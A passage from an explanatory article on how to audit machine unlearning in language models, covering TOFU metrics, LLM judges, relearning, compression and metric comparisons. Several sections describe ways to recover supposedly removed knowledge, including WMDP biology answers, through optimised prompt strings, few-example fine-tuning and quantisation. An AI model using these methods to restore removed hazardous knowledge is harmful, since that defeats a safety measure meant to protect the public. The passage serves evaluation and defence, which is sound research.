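NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also had forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors. Forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions, a value of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two distributions. A model with that score could still leak information about the forgotten authors, even on ordinary prompts.

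The recovery rates are harder to interpret because the paper gives none for a model that never trained on the two authors, which would sometimes guess correctly. In the paper's main example, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti after SimNPO, but anyone might guess that from his name. Other replies are much better evidence. After AltPO, the model named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won, and after NPO it repeated a long sentence about another author's parents word for word.

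The automatic judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies and disagreed with the judge on three. In two of those, the judge counted a made-up answer as a leak. For example, it gave a score of 0.74 to a reply that named an architect and a journalist as the author's parents, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. In the third, it scored a real leak 0.01 below the threshold. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but a judge that counts plausible inventions as leaks would produce a high recovery rate even for a retrained model.

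The study therefore shows that some of the facts, but not necessarily three quarters, survived unlearning that looked almost perfect on TOFU's main measure.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages had a leak rate of only 2.95%, but this rate was measured by text overlap instead of by the judge. No leaks appeared in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the models replied in those languages and the replies weren't translated, even correct answers would have overlapped little with an English reference.

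Gupta and colleagues also tested methods that change the prompt instead of the weights. For one of these, SPUL, forget quality fell from 0.266 with two forgotten authors to about 0.001 with 20, which they call a collapse. But the larger set has ten times as many questions, so the statistical test behind forget quality detects smaller differences. The largest gap between SPUL and the retrained model, calculated from the p-values, shrank from 22.5 points to about 14. Forget quality should therefore not be compared between forget sets of different sizes.

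### When the test teaches the model

If a prompt or extra training brings a fact back, the model may have retained it, or the test may have supplied it. Feng and colleagues show that this problem affects TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors, and its accuracy rose significantly on questions about the others, which it had never trained on. Since the authors are unrelated, the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

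Long optimised prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues discuss an attack that uses an automatically found 100-token string to recover answers to WMDP's biology questions. With about 32,000 possible tokens in each position, the string can hold up to 1,500 bits. Encoding correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all of those answers.

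That is an upper limit, and a search based on fewer than ten questions would be unlikely to find such a code by accident. In a more direct test, they fine-tuned a small model until it memorised the answers, then searched for a string that worked on it. Adding the string to the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. A string can therefore raise scores even when there is no unlearning to undo, though it might do so by improving how the model answers multiple-choice questions rather than by giving it facts.

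They recommend limiting how much information a test can add. Where a retrained model exists, the auditor can also run the same test on it. Information from the test should help both models, so only the difference between their results is evidence of remaining knowledge.

#### Relearning

Relearning time is as useful for language models as for image classifiers, provided the auditor controls what the extra training contains. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

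An auditor can also avoid teaching the answers by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups that can't be inferred from each other, then fine-tuning the model on one group and testing it on the other. 新智元 reports that an earlier study of this kind recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

Feng and colleagues found that models tended to need fewer examples to relearn knowledge when the new training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. An auditor who tries only one format could therefore miss knowledge that another would bring back.

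#### Compression

Developers often compress language models to run them on ordinary computers, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a LessWrong post, reports that earlier experiments with MUSE found that 4-bit compression restored a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge. It repeats the result on TOFU with a different model and extends it to pruning, which removes small weights.

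Rounding is a likely explanation. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values become 0.5, so the change disappears. A method that makes many small adjustments can lose most of its effect this way.

Compression is a useful test because it adds no information about the forget set. If knowledge comes back, the full-precision model must still have had it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, since larger changes to the model could survive compression and still only hide the knowledge. The auditor should test every version that the company plans to release.

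### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues used relearning and compression to compare 12 measures of forgetting. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on data in various formats about the authors in TOFU's forget set, and another 30 on similar data without those authors. A measure's *faithfulness* is its AUC for distinguishing the two groups.

They then took about 400 unlearned models and kept those that were still useful and that the measure had classified as having forgotten. A measure loses points if compression brings the knowledge back, or if unlearned models relearn faster than the retrained one. If the same extra training raises a knowledge score by 0.3 for the retrained model and 0.6 for the unlearned one, the relearning score is 0.5. These are some of the results:

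| Measure | Faithfulness | Relearning | Compression | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Text overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength was the best measure overall. It reflects how little of an answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure but did badly on relearning, so a model can pass it and then relearn the facts quickly. Dorna and colleagues warn against relying only on membership tests, because even harmless changes to a model can reverse the results.

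Faithfulness doesn't test how a measure treats over-forgotten models, though, because it only compares models that learned the facts with models that never did. A measure could get a perfect faithfulness score and still reward over-forgetting. In the paper's own ranking of unlearning methods, the memorisation part of the score does reward it, giving GradDiff, a version of gradient ascent, 0.97 and the retrained model only 0.31. GradDiff's privacy score is close to zero.

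The best measure also depends on the task. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model that answers questions about images, and two measures of text overlap ranked highest. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust than the truth ratio.

### Removing a document or removing a fact

Retraining without a document doesn't remove facts that other documents also contain, so an auditor has to test for information found only in the deleted document. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to delete its article about a mayor's resignation, and 30 other papers in the training data covered the same story. The auditor should test for the article's exact wording or a detail that nobody else reported. If the auditor asked whether the mayor resigned, a perfectly unlearned model would wrongly fail because it could still answer correctly from the other papers' coverage.

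TOFU's invented authors avoid this problem because no other document mentions them. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they question what it would mean for a model to forget a former president. TOFU scores are weak evidence of whether a method would work for such widely documented people.

Unlearning a document should sometimes make a model answer more questions correctly. If errors in the document replaced correct facts the model had learned earlier, a model that never trained on it would still know those facts. *RESTOR* (Rezaei et al., 2025) tests for this and finds that some methods only make the model forget, without restoring what it would otherwise have known.

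Developers who remove hazardous knowledge instead want the model not to know how to carry out an attack, no matter how many documents explain it. A model retrained without one of those documents would be a useless reference, and it makes sense to count any recovery of the knowledge as a failure, as the Anthropic study does. But the auditor still has to check what else was lost. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage that standard benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. The researchers were searching for such gaps, so ordinary users wouldn't see this failure rate.
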